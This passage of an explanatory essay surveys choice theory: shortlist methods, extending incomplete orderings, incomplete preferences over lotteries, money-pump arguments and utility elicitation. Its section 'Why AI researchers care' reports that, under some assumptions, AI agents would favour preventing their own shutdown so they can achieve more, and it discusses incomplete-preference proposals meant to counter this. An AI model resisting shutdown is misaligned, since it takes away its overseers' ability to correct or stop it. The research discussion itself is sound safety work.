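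None of these rules uses the person's reasons. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have tried to bring reasons into the formal theory with their reason-based account of choice, which they applied to context-dependence in 2016. According to *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018), they were responding to decision theory's attempt to explain actions purely in terms of preferences and beliefs. In the paper's view, the gap between decision theory and philosophical accounts is still large, and this gap makes it harder for analysts to explain their recommendations to clients.

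The diner's case shows why reasons matter for predicting new choices. If he switches to steak because frog's legs on the menu indicate a skilled cook, he will probably also switch when the menu offers snails. A rule that mentions only frog's legs doesn't cover snails. But his recorded choices fit other reasons equally well, so the analyst would have to ask him why he switched.

### Applying criteria in sequence

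A person might also use several criteria for every choice, always in the same order. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2004) focuses on the case of two criteria, which it calls a rational shortlist method. The first criterion removes every option that it ranks below another on the menu, and the second picks from what remains. Neither criterion has to rank every pair of options. An investor might rule out any portfolio that is clearly riskier than another, then choose the one with the highest expected return from the rest.

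Shortlisting can explain the drinks record, in which someone chose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea, and tea from all three. Suppose coffee beats juice on the shortlisting criterion, while on the deciding criterion tea beats coffee and juice beats tea. When all three drinks are available, coffee eliminates juice, and tea then beats coffee. With only tea and juice, nothing eliminates juice, and it beats tea on the deciding criterion. Because the criteria and their order never change, they also predict choices from new menus of the same options.

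Manzini and Mariotti prove that two criteria can explain a full record exactly when it meets two conditions:

- If the person chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses x from the menu that combines them.
- If she chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that contains y, she never chooses y from a menu in between that contains x.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any sequence of criteria, however long. If an option beats each of the others in a direct choice, it must also be chosen from the whole menu, because nothing can eliminate it. A sequence of criteria therefore can't explain someone who always picks the second-best option, since the lowest-ranked option then wins every pair but never wins a larger menu. The diner's choices fit only if he would choose frog's legs over chicken. On the full menu, frog's legs then eliminate chicken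 and steak eliminates frog's legs, while chicken still beats steak when they are the only two dishes. More generally, Manzini and Mariotti show that with finitely many options, any inconsistent pattern that fits a sequence of criteria must include a cycle in the choices from pairs.

However, some shortlisting behaviour needs more than two orderings under the method of Kalai and colleagues. In an example from Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, a person prefers x to y and y to z. A fourth option eliminates x from her shortlist and a fifth eliminates both x and y, but she likes both of these new options less than z. She chooses x from the first three options, y if the fourth is added, and z if the fifth is added as well. Each of these choices needs a different ordering, because x, y and z are available every time.

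Fixed sequences of criteria may seem too rigid, since a house buyer who puts price first would turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few pounds. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, therefore study criteria that ignore differences below a threshold. With finitely many options, sequences of such criteria explain exactly the same choices as sequences of acyclic criteria. This holds even if each criterion only sorts options into good, neutral and bad.

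The greater difficulty is that several pairs of criteria usually fit the same behaviour. In *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, Dutta and Horan (2013) identify which comparisons the choices determine. The shortlisting criterion must rank a above b if the person chooses b from a menu but switches to a third option when a is added. The deciding criterion must rank a above b if she chooses a from one menu and b from a larger one, and both menus contain a and b. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) gives a similar analysis of a variant in which the shortlisting criterion removes only the worst options.

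In the drinks record, adding coffee to tea and juice changes her choice from juice to tea, so coffee must beat juice on the shortlisting criterion. Juice must beat tea on the deciding criterion. Her preference for tea over coffee could come from either criterion. If one option always eliminates another from the shortlist, the deciding criterion can rank the two either way. The deciding criterion could therefore be any of the three orderings that put juice above tea.

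This matters if one of the criteria is the person's real preference. Dutta and Horan discuss two ways this could happen. If shortlisting reflects limited attention, so that she overlooks juice when coffee is next to it, the deciding criterion is her real preference. We then know only that she prefers juice to tea. The nearest ordering under the swaps index (tea, coffee, juice) reverses this comparison, and the unambiguous choice relation omits it. Dutta and Horan prove that whenever a full record fits a shortlist method, the unambiguous choice relation contains none of the comparisons that must belong to the deciding criterion.

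But if the deciding criterion only breaks ties, the shortlisting criterion is her real preference. She then prefers coffee to juice, may prefer tea to coffee, and has no preference between tea and juice. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs evidence other than her choices, such as whether she noticed the juice.

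## Extending an incomplete ordering to a complete one

Several of these procedures return rankings with gaps. The transitive core may rank only a few pairs, and a shortlisting criterion may leave tea and juice unranked. An analyst who needs a complete ordering then has to fill the gaps without changing the existing rankings. The result is called an extension, or completion, of the incomplete ordering. Extensions exist under weak conditions, and there are usually a great many.

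### Szpilrajn's theorem

A partial order is a transitive relation that has no ties between different options but may leave some pairs unranked. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a strict ranking of all the options.

If there are finitely many options, one can extend the ordering as in niplav's second algorithm, by repeatedly placing an option that none of the remaining ones beats. Such an option always exists, because otherwise one could keep moving to a better option and eventually return to an earlier one, which is impossible in a partial order. The result respects every original ranking because one places each option only after everything that beats it.

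An infinite set may have no unbeaten option, for example, when the options are sums of money and more is always better. Szpilrajn's original proof, which Andrikopoulos (2017) describes in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, covers this case in two steps.

The first step adds a single comparison. Suppose x and y are unranked and we want y above x. To keep the relation transitive, we must put y and everything above y over x and everything below x. These new rankings can't contradict an existing one. If they put a above b when b was already above a, then x would be at least as good as b, b better than a, and a at least as good as y. By transitivity, x would already have been above y, but we assumed they were unranked.

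The second step applies Zorn's lemma to the set of all partial orders that extend the original one. If some of these orders form a sequence in which each contains the one before, combining them gives another partial order, because any contradiction would involve only a few comparisons and would already appear in one member of the sequence. Zorn's lemma then guarantees a partial order that no further comparison can enlarge. This order must rank every pair, because otherwise the first step would enlarge it.

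This proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that an extension exists without giving a rule for finding one. It relies on Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. That axiom says that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets even when no rule picks one out. Some form of it is needed to prove that every incomplete ordering can be extended. For example, given a complete ordering of infinitely many pairs of identical socks, one could select the higher-ranked sock from each pair, but the other standard axioms of set theory don't guarantee that such a selection exists. The axiom isn't needed if the options come in a numbered list, even an infinite one, because one can then settle the pairs of options in a fixed order.

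### Suzumura's condition

Szpilrajn's theorem requires transitivity, but many relations that aren't transitive also have extensions. In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it contains no chain in which each option is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly preferred to the first. An extension has to keep strict preferences strict, since otherwise any relation could be extended by declaring every option equally good.

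The condition is necessary because a transitive extension would turn the chain into "x is at least as good as y", which contradicts the strict preference for y. It is sufficient because adding every comparison that follows from a chain produces a transitive relation and, under the condition, cancels no strict preference. Merging tied options and applying Szpilrajn's theorem to the merged groups then gives a complete ordering. Bossert points out in *Suzumura‐consistent relations* that transitivity is sufficient for an extension to exist, but Suzumura's condition is weaker and is also necessary.

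The unambiguous choice relation from the drinks record passes the test although it is not transitive. It ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, but does not compare tea with juice. The only complete ordering that extends it ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third.

The coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one gram of sugar fails it, even though none of her strict preferences form a cycle. She is indifferent between each cup and the next, sweeter one, but she prefers the last cup to the first. Her preferences pass if the analyst treats cups she can't tell apart as unranked instead of equally good. With three cups, each 0.9 grams sweeter than the one before, the only ranking left is the third cup over the first. The analyst could then extend it by ordering the cups by sweetness, or by putting the middle cup on top. The four-option example fails under either reading,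 so an analyst would have to break its cycles before extending it.

### What the extensions have in common

Szpilrajn's first step can put either option of an unranked pair on top, so either ranking of the pair can be extended to a complete ordering. This holds for every unranked pair in a partial order. If the relation isn't transitive, it holds only for pairs that no chain connects, which is why we can't choose freely how to rank tea and juice in the drinks record. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a stronger version, in which we can take any set of options that are all unranked against each other, order them in any way, and still extend the result to all the options.

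In 1941 Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller used Szpilrajn's theorem to show that a partial order consists of exactly the rankings that all its complete extensions share. Every extension keeps the original rankings, and for each unranked pair, two extensions disagree about the order. The full set of extensions therefore preserves the original information exactly. Choosing only one adds rankings that the preferences don't support, because each added ranking is reversed in some other extension.

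Far fewer orderings are often enough to recover the original. Suppose an agent ranks A over B and C over D, and makes no other comparisons. The two orderings A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B agree only on those two comparisons. The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete orderings that together agree on exactly its comparisons, which is 2 here. For lotteries, a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ordering in the same way.

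### Counting and averaging extensions

With only A over B and C over D, there are six extensions:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- A, C, D, B
- C, A, B, D
- C, A, D, B
- C, D, A, B

The number grows quickly. Two separate rankings of ten options each have 184,756 extensions.

One way to get a single result is to average each option's position over all the extensions. This always respects the original rankings, because an option that beats another comes earlier in every extension. In the example, A and C tie with an average position of 1.67, ahead of B and D at 3.33. Averaging turns the agent's inability to compare A with C into indifference. It also ranks A above D, although she never compared them and one extension ranks D above A.

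The averages also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the agent learns of an option E that is worse than D:

| Options | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without E | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 | – |
| With E | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

C now ranks above A, and D above B. The agent has learned nothing new about any of the first four options. C has moved up only because it now has two options below it, while A still has one.

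Averaging treats every extension as equally probable. This would be reasonable if the options had true values drawn independently from the same distribution, and the recorded rankings were the only evidence about those values. In that case, averaging estimates an ordering that the agent has but hasn't fully reported. If the agent has no view about how A and C compare, there is no such ordering to estimate, and the equal weights are the analyst's choice.

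Picking one extension at random requires the same choice. An analyst who gives all six extensions the same chance gets A, B, C, D one time in six. Another might toss a coin for each unranked pair, starting with B and C. If B wins, A must rank above C and D, and B must rank above D, so this method returns A, B, C, D half the time.

A further method ranks one option above another if most extensions do. With enough options, these majority rankings can form a cycle, the problem the extension was meant to avoid.

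Finding one extension is fast, but Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting all of them is #P-complete. This makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case. Computing the share of extensions that put one option above another is just as hard, and average positions are sums of such shares. Random sampling can estimate the count to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. For 20 options, one can also count exactly by working up from small sets to large ones, as with Kemeny's rule.

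Instead of averaging, the analyst can ask the agent another question. Some questions are much more useful than others. In the four-option case, asking about A and C leaves three extensions whatever the answer. Asking about B and C leaves one if she prefers B, but five if she prefers C. Sergey Kislitsyn conjectured in 1968 that there is always a question for which either answer leaves at most two thirds of the extensions. The conjecture remains unproved, though mathematicians have established slightly weaker bounds. Asking more questions doesn't help if the agent has no preference to report.

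### A complete ordering without a utility function

A complete ordering has a utility function whenever the options can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. Each option's utility is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over the numbers n of all worse options. If x beats y, x's sum includes every term in y's sum plus y's own term, so it is larger.

A complete and transitive ordering may have no utility function when there are too many options to put in a numbered list. The lexicographic order is an example. Suppose a patient ranks treatments by life expectancy and breaks ties by choosing the cheaper one, and both life expectancy and cost can be any non-negative real number. If a utility function represented this ordering, then for every life expectancy t it would give a treatment costing £0 a higher number than one costing £1. These two numbers are the ends of an interval. Intervals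 for different values of t can't overlap, because the patient prefers the treatment with the longer life expectancy even if it costs more. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every t. But the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the non-negative real numbers can't, so no such utility function exists.

Whether a utility function exists can therefore depend on which extension the analyst picks. Suppose the patient has said only that one treatment is better than another if it is better in life expectancy or cost and no worse in the other respect. The lexicographic order extends this partial order. So does ranking treatments by life expectancy minus a fixed multiple of cost, which allows ties and uses that difference as the utility function. Andrikopoulos surveys results on extensions that preserve further properties, such as continuity,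 which roughly requires that very small changes to the options never reverse a strict preference. The lexicographic order violates continuity because the slightest difference in life expectancy outweighs any difference in cost. It does have a utility function if the analyst measures life expectancy in whole days and cost in whole pence, because the treatments can then be put in a list.

### Utilities from "other things equal" statements

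People often state general preferences about features of options instead of comparing complete options. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives the example of someone who prefers a programming tutor with an A in software engineering to one without, other things being equal. This preference ranks two tutors who differ only in that grade, but not two who also differ in whether they have graduated or can work on Tuesdays.

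Their algorithm turns a set of such statements into a utility function. It describes each outcome by yes-or-no features and draws an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a statement ranks the first above the second. With four features, one statement about two of them produces four arrows, one for each combination of values of the other two. If the graph has a cycle, the statements are inconsistent and the algorithm can't use them. Otherwise the graph defines a partial order, which the algorithm must then extend to a complete one.

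McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to do this. Suppose the statements rank outcome 1 over 2, 3 over 4, and 4 over both 5 and 6, and don't mention outcome 7:

| Outcome | Longest chain below it | Number of outcomes below it | Longest chain overall minus longest chain above it | One complete ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
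| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four utility functions agree with every statement, but they differ on how to order outcomes that the statements leave unordered. Outcome 1 is worse than outcome 3 in the first two columns, ties with it in the third and is better in the fourth. Outcome 7 ties for last place in the first two columns, ties for first in the third and comes last in the fourth. McGeachie (2002) calls the relationship between such outcomes "somewhat arbitrary" in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, a master's thesis with the same title as the joint paper. The numbers also represent only the order of the outcomes.

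With N features there are 2^N outcomes, so the cost of this method can grow exponentially. A few statements are enough to cause this. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let x stand for any value that is the same on both sides. The following four statements put all 16 outcomes in a single chain:

- xxx1 over xxx0
- xx10 over xx01
- x100 over x011
- 1000 over 0111

This is a lexicographic order, in which the first feature matters most. With 30 features, 30 such statements produce a chain of over a billion outcomes. Unlike the treatment example, this order has a simple utility function. With four features, the value of each outcome is the number it represents in binary. So the example shows that following the arrows can be slow, but not that every method must be slow. McGeachie and Doyle left the complexity of the problem open.

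*Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002), a companion paper, reduces the computation by dividing the features into groups. Each group gets its own small graph and utility function, and the total utility is a weighted sum of these functions. This requires that preferences within one group never depend on features in another. The method starts by assuming that every feature is independent of the others, and merges two groups only if a pair of statements contradicts this. For example, if someone prefers to carry an umbrella when it rains and to leave it at home when it doesn't, the method puts the umbrella and the rain in the same group. If she had stated only the first preference, the method would find no contradiction and would rank carrying the umbrella higher in dry weather too.

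Statements that are consistent overall can conflict within a group. Suppose the client prefers tutors with an A and tutors who can work on Tuesdays, other things being equal. The client also prefers a tutor with an A who can't work on Tuesdays to one without an A who can. The Tuesday part of this last statement favours a tutor who can't work then, which contradicts the preference for tutors who can. The algorithm sets the last statement aside for the Tuesday group and keeps it for the grade group. It uses a constraint solver to choose which statements to set aside, keeping each statement in at least one group.

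The weights then have to account for what the algorithm set aside. If an A and Tuesday availability each score 1 within their groups, the last statement holds as long as the A has the larger weight. With weights of 2 and 1, the four kinds of tutor have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A linear program looks for weights that satisfy all such inequalities at once. If there is no solution, the algorithm goes back to the full graph and its exponential worst case (McGeachie, 2005, *Recompiling Utility Functions in a Changing World*).

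## Completing preferences over lotteries

A complete ordering of outcomes doesn't determine how to rank lotteries over them. An analyst could rank each unranked pair of lotteries separately, as Szpilrajn's theorem allows, but the resulting order would usually violate independence. Economists have therefore asked which parts of expected utility theory still hold if one drops completeness and keeps the other axioms.

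### A set of utility functions

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a remark quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). He showed that preferences with gaps can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference the agent has. But this function also ranks the pairs she can't compare, so one can't recover the gaps from it.

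Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of filling the gaps. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If one lottery has the higher expected utility under some functions and the lower under others, the agent's preferences do not rank the two. They prove that this multi-utility representation exists if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does.

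Under independence, the preference between two lotteries depends only on the differences between their probabilities. The differences that count as improvements form a cone, because adding two improvements or scaling one up or down gives another improvement. A single utility function splits differences into two halves, those that raise expected utility and those that lower it. One function is enough to describe the cone when preferences are complete, because the cone is then one of these halves. Gaps in the preferences make the cone narrower, so describing it takes several functions, sometimes infinitely many.

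Suppose someone judges three job offers by what they would do for her career and for her family:

| Offer | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

She can't rank any two of the offers, because the two functions order them in opposite ways. But she has some preferences over lotteries. An even chance of x or z has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions, so she prefers y, which has 0.6 under both. She also prefers y to any other lottery between x and z that gives x a probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

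### Weights and scales

The obvious way to complete her preferences is to take a weighted average of the two functions. Apart from changes of scale, the averages in which both weights are positive are the only functions that satisfy all four axioms and keep every preference she has. If career has weight w, offers x, y and z have utilities w, 0.6 and 1 − w. Offer x is best when w is above 0.6, z when w is below 0.4, and y in between.

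Equal weights select y, but they are not neutral, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. If the analyst doubles the family function, y scores (0.6 + 1.2)/2 = 0.9 and z scores (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so z becomes the best offer, although both functions still represent the same preferences. Normalisation rules, such as those the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed, can fix the scales and so give equal weights a meaning, but the choice of rule then determines the trade-off.

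The list of functions is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the analyst adds a third function that weights career at 10% and family at 90%. This changes none of her preferences, because the new function agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. But averaging all three gives z a score of 0.63 and y a score of 0.6.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley discusses this exchange-rate problem for planners who care about both the total and the average wellbeing of a population. A weighting that seems reasonable today could fail if new technology allowed a much larger population, because the total would then far outweigh the average. Eckersley argues that more complicated rules have the same problem, including a voting "parliament" of objectives and a formula that prioritizes whichever objective is doing worst.

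A person who has to choose might also settle on a different weight each time. If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the job seeker picks y over x 60% of the time, y over z 60%, and x over z 50%. An analyst who fitted a Bradley–Terry model would conclude that she slightly prefers y and makes many mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data used to train AI systems on human preferences because forcing people to compare incomparable options can make a fully rational person look only boundedly rational.

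### Cautious completion

Another approach is to score each lottery by whichever function rates it lowest. Offers x and z then score 0, y scores 0.6, and an even chance of x or z scores 0.5. This ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. Since x and z tie, replacing x with z in that lottery should make no difference, but it lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. The ranking also depends on how the functions are scaled. Adding 1 to every family score leaves the preferences behind that function unchanged, but the career score is then never higher than the family score, so it alone determines the ranking and x comes first.

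In 2010 Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler derived a rule of this kind for agents who have one utility function but are unsure of the probabilities. It relies on a principle of caution, under which an agent who can't say that an uncertain option is better than a sure one takes the sure one. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015) developed a version for several utility functions over money. For each function, the analyst finds the sure sum that is as good as the lottery. The lottery's value is the lowest of these sums. Rescaling the functions doesn't change this value.

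This rule can produce the Allais pattern. Suppose an agent is torn between two utility functions, u and v, which both give 0 to winning nothing and 1 to 500 million francs. Function u gives 0.10 to 5 million and 0.95 to 100 million, while v gives 0.10 to 1 million and 0.80 to 100 million. Between these points, both follow straight lines. The four Allais lotteries are then worth these sure sums, in millions:

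| Lottery | Under u | Under v | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L2: 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100 | 99.5 | 124 | 99.5 |
| L3: 11% chance of 100 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| L4: 10% chance of 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which no single utility function can represent. Her doubts about how to value risk lower the value of L2 but not of L1, because L1 involves no risk. If the Allais pattern is an error, cautious completion can introduce it into preferences that didn't contain it.

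An analyst can instead keep completeness and give up transitivity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) contrasts two ways of using a set of beliefs. Bewley preferences rank one option above another only if all the beliefs support that ranking, so they are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Justifiable preferences need the support of only one belief, so they are complete but may be intransitive. The justifiable approach, applied to the job seeker's two functions, turns every unranked pair into a tie. Offer x then ties with both y and an even chance of x or z, even though y beats that lottery.

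### Bargaining between the functions

One can also treat the two utility functions as if they belonged to two people negotiating. John Nash's 1950 solution selects the lottery with the largest product of gains over a fallback point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. Doubling one function doubles every product, so the scale of each function doesn't affect which lottery is selected.

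If the fallback is 0 for both career and family, the solution is y, with a product of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the job seeker would otherwise keep a job worth 0.5 to her career and 0 to her family, the solution is instead a lottery with a 3/8 chance of x and a 5/8 chance of y. Its product is (0.75 − 0.5) × 0.375 ≈ 0.094, compared with 0.06 for y alone.

A conflict within one person often has no obvious fallback. The analyst could use the person's current situation or the worst available outcome, and these can lead to different answers. Ranking lotteries by the product also violates independence because, with a fallback of 0, x and z both score 0 but an even chance of either scores 0.25.

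### A money pump against gaps

Each of these rules adds something that the agent's preferences don't contain. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires her to complete her preferences at all. The main argument that it does is a money pump in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*.

Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange, even when either one comes with a small fee. She has the apple, and a trader offers to swap it for a choice between the orange and the apple minus 1p. If she accepts and then picks the apple minus 1p, she has paid for something she could have kept for free. But she doesn't have to do this, since she could pick the orange.

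Gustafsson therefore adds a principle of precaution: don't exchange a sure option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and can't get you anything better. The trader now makes up to four offers, each of which she sees only if she has declined the previous ones:

1. The apple minus 1p.
2. The apple minus 2p.
3. The orange.
4. A choice between the original apple and the orange minus 1p.

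She knows the sequence in advance and reasons backwards. At the last step, she might pick the orange minus 1p, and the apple is no better than the orange, so as a precaution she takes the orange at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between the apple minus 2p and the orange, and she might pick either. Declining at step 1 could therefore leave her with the apple minus 2p but couldn't get her anything she prefers to the apple minus 1p, so she pays the penny.

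The defence of precaution starts from the claim that it is irrational to give up the apple and later pick the apple minus 1p. Gustafsson assumes that one of the two choices must then be irrational. It can't be the later one, because the agent has no preference between the options still available and the lost apple is a sunk cost, so it must be the earlier one. He also assumes that what the agent does afterwards can't make a choice rational, so giving up the apple is irrational even if she goes on to pick the orange.

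The weakest of these premises is that only the options still available matter. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley points out that an agent could adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she had declined the apple minus 1p, she would also decline the apple minus 2p. If she then declined the orange, she would pick the apple at step 4. She ends up with the apple or the orange and pays nothing. This policy takes account of past options, but it never makes her choose something she likes less than another available option. It only determines her choice when she has no preference, and it is hard to see what is irrational about that.

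Gustafsson assumes that rational preferences do not force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely. He does not claim that incomplete preferences will cost anyone money in practice. So even if he is right about rationality, it doesn't follow that real agents will complete their preferences.

### Avoiding losses without completing

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a policy like Thornley's works in general. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that is not worse than another plan that was available earlier. Her preferences need only satisfy Suzumura's condition. When she knows all the consequences, she never ends up with an outcome worse than another she could have had. Petersen extends the result to chance events, even when the agent's later plans affect their probabilities.

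The policy might still complete her preferences in practice. If she has turned down an apple for an orange and is then unexpectedly offered a bruised apple for the orange, she has to refuse, although she can't compare the orange with the bruised apple. Petersen proves that this effect has limits. Suppose the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable exactly when they belong to the same group. Then her choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

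Petersen argues that no completion happens when the agent knows its future options. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick either one. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay. The AI researcher John Wentworth replied that this moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent behaves as if it had complete preferences. Both descriptions fit the behaviour in any single run. Only many runs would show the difference, because an agent with a gap in its preferences could sometimes choose the hay and sometimes the water.

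### Contracts between subagents

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to expect completion. They imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a new topping only if both prefer it:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They could both gain by each giving up that one veto, because they could then swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

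Suppose that out of 100 pizzas, 20 start as mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, while 60 start as anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. If both men always gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 points on each of 20 pizzas and lose 1 point on each of 60, so he would refuse. Instead, they can hold a random draw when they sign the contract and remove David's veto with probability 1/3. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas then become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, 20 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, and each man gains 20 points on average.

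Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If there are no such trios, options the agent can't compare behave like ties, and a utility function exists. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to keep completing them until it maximises some utility function.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one decision rule, in which the agent ignores the future and rejects any trade that is worse according to one of its utility functions. An agent that follows this rule misses possible gains, but agents that follow a policy like Petersen's don't have the same losses to recover. An agent with a gap in its preferences also doesn't have to contain subagents, since the gap may just mean that it has no view.

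Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses. Their subagents ignore the future when trading but plan ahead when signing contracts. The argument also assumes that the subagents expect the same offers, and negotiations could break down. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which utility function the agent ends up with. That depends on how the subagents bargain, so the problem of the fallback point returns.

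### Objections from single gambles

Some arguments against gaps don't involve a series of trades. The job seeker prefers y to an even chance of x or z, but she doesn't prefer y to x or to z. This violates a principle Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance, under which you can prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences that satisfy the axioms never violate this principle. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman proves that the principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness.

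In a second puzzle, a coin toss has put an apple in one box and an orange in the other, and someone then adds a penny to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right, but of slightly better prizes. However the coin landed, though, the agent can't compare the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left box. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle that lets her choose either. A multi-utility representation supports preferring the left box if every utility function in it values the penny, because every function then gives that box a higher expected utility.

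These puzzles show that an agent with gaps in her preferences has to give up some principle that complete preferences satisfy automatically, but not that she will lose anything. For the job seeker, y is a compromise that serves both her career and her family better than the lottery does on average, so it seems reasonable for her to prefer it.

### Why AI researchers care

Much of the recent interest comes from the problem of designing an AI system that lets people shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's assumptions about such agents, which include that they plan by backward induction and have transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available. Under these assumptions, many agents seem to favour preventing shutdown because they expect to achieve more if they keep running. Thornley's proposed solution relies on gaps in the agent's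 preferences, so it would fail if the agent filled those gaps in the wrong way.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, side with Thornley and Petersen, arguing that rational agency doesn't require maximising expected utility and that designers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only locally. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent's utility function can cover its own actions as well as the resulting state of the world, so even complete preferences can include a preference for acting safely. This makes the dispute less decisive for safety. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can have incomplete preferences without choosing dominated plans, but they don't establish that training would produce such an agent or that it would stay that way if it could modify itself.

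## Correcting elicited utilities for known departures from expected utility

The rules for completing preferences take the agent's stated comparisons as given. Decision analysts who measure utilities often can't take people's answers as given, because answers about gambles depart from expected utility in regular ways. An analyst who knows the size of these departures can try to correct the answers for them, while keeping expected utility as the standard for the decision.

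### Three ways of asking

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a person values another 12 years of life, on a scale where immediate death is 0 and 40 more years is 1.

In the probability-equivalence method, which health economists call the standard gamble, the person compares 12 years for certain with a treatment that gives 40 years with probability p and immediate death otherwise. She states the p that makes her indifferent, and that p is the utility of 12 years.

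In the certainty-equivalence method, the interviewer fixes the probability and the respondent gives the number of years. If she says that 12 years for certain is as good as an even chance of 40 years or death, the utility of 12 years is 0.5.

The tradeoff method, which Wakker and Deneffe published in 1996, compares two gambles on the same coin toss. On tails, the first gamble gives 55 years and the second gives 45. On heads, the first gives nothing and the second gives x years. The analyst finds the x that makes the gambles equally good, puts that number in place of "nothing" in the first gamble, and asks again. Each increase in x compensates for the same 10 years lost on tails, so the answers are equally spaced in utility. The spacing stays equal even if a person misjudges the chance of heads, because they misjudge it in the same way each time. One participant in an experiment described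 below gave 2, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 23 years, which means that the seven years from 16 to 23 were worth only as much as the first two. However, an error in an early answer carries over to all the later ones.

Under expected utility the three methods must agree, but in practice they don't. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people for a certainty equivalent and later asked them the matching probability question, or the reverse. Someone who equates 12 years for certain with an even chance of 40 should answer 50% when later asked what chance of 40 years is as good as 12 for certain. This holds even if 50% feels like 42% to her, because it should feel that way both times. But probability equivalence gave systematically higher utilities, so distorted probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

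The usual explanation adds loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. When the analyst fixes the 12 years and varies the probability, the person seems to treat the 12 years as hers already. She would then risk a loss by taking the treatment, so she demands a high chance of success. When the analyst varies the sure number of years, she has no fixed number to compare outcomes with. She seems to compare them with death instead, so every outcome is a gain.

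### Deriving the correction

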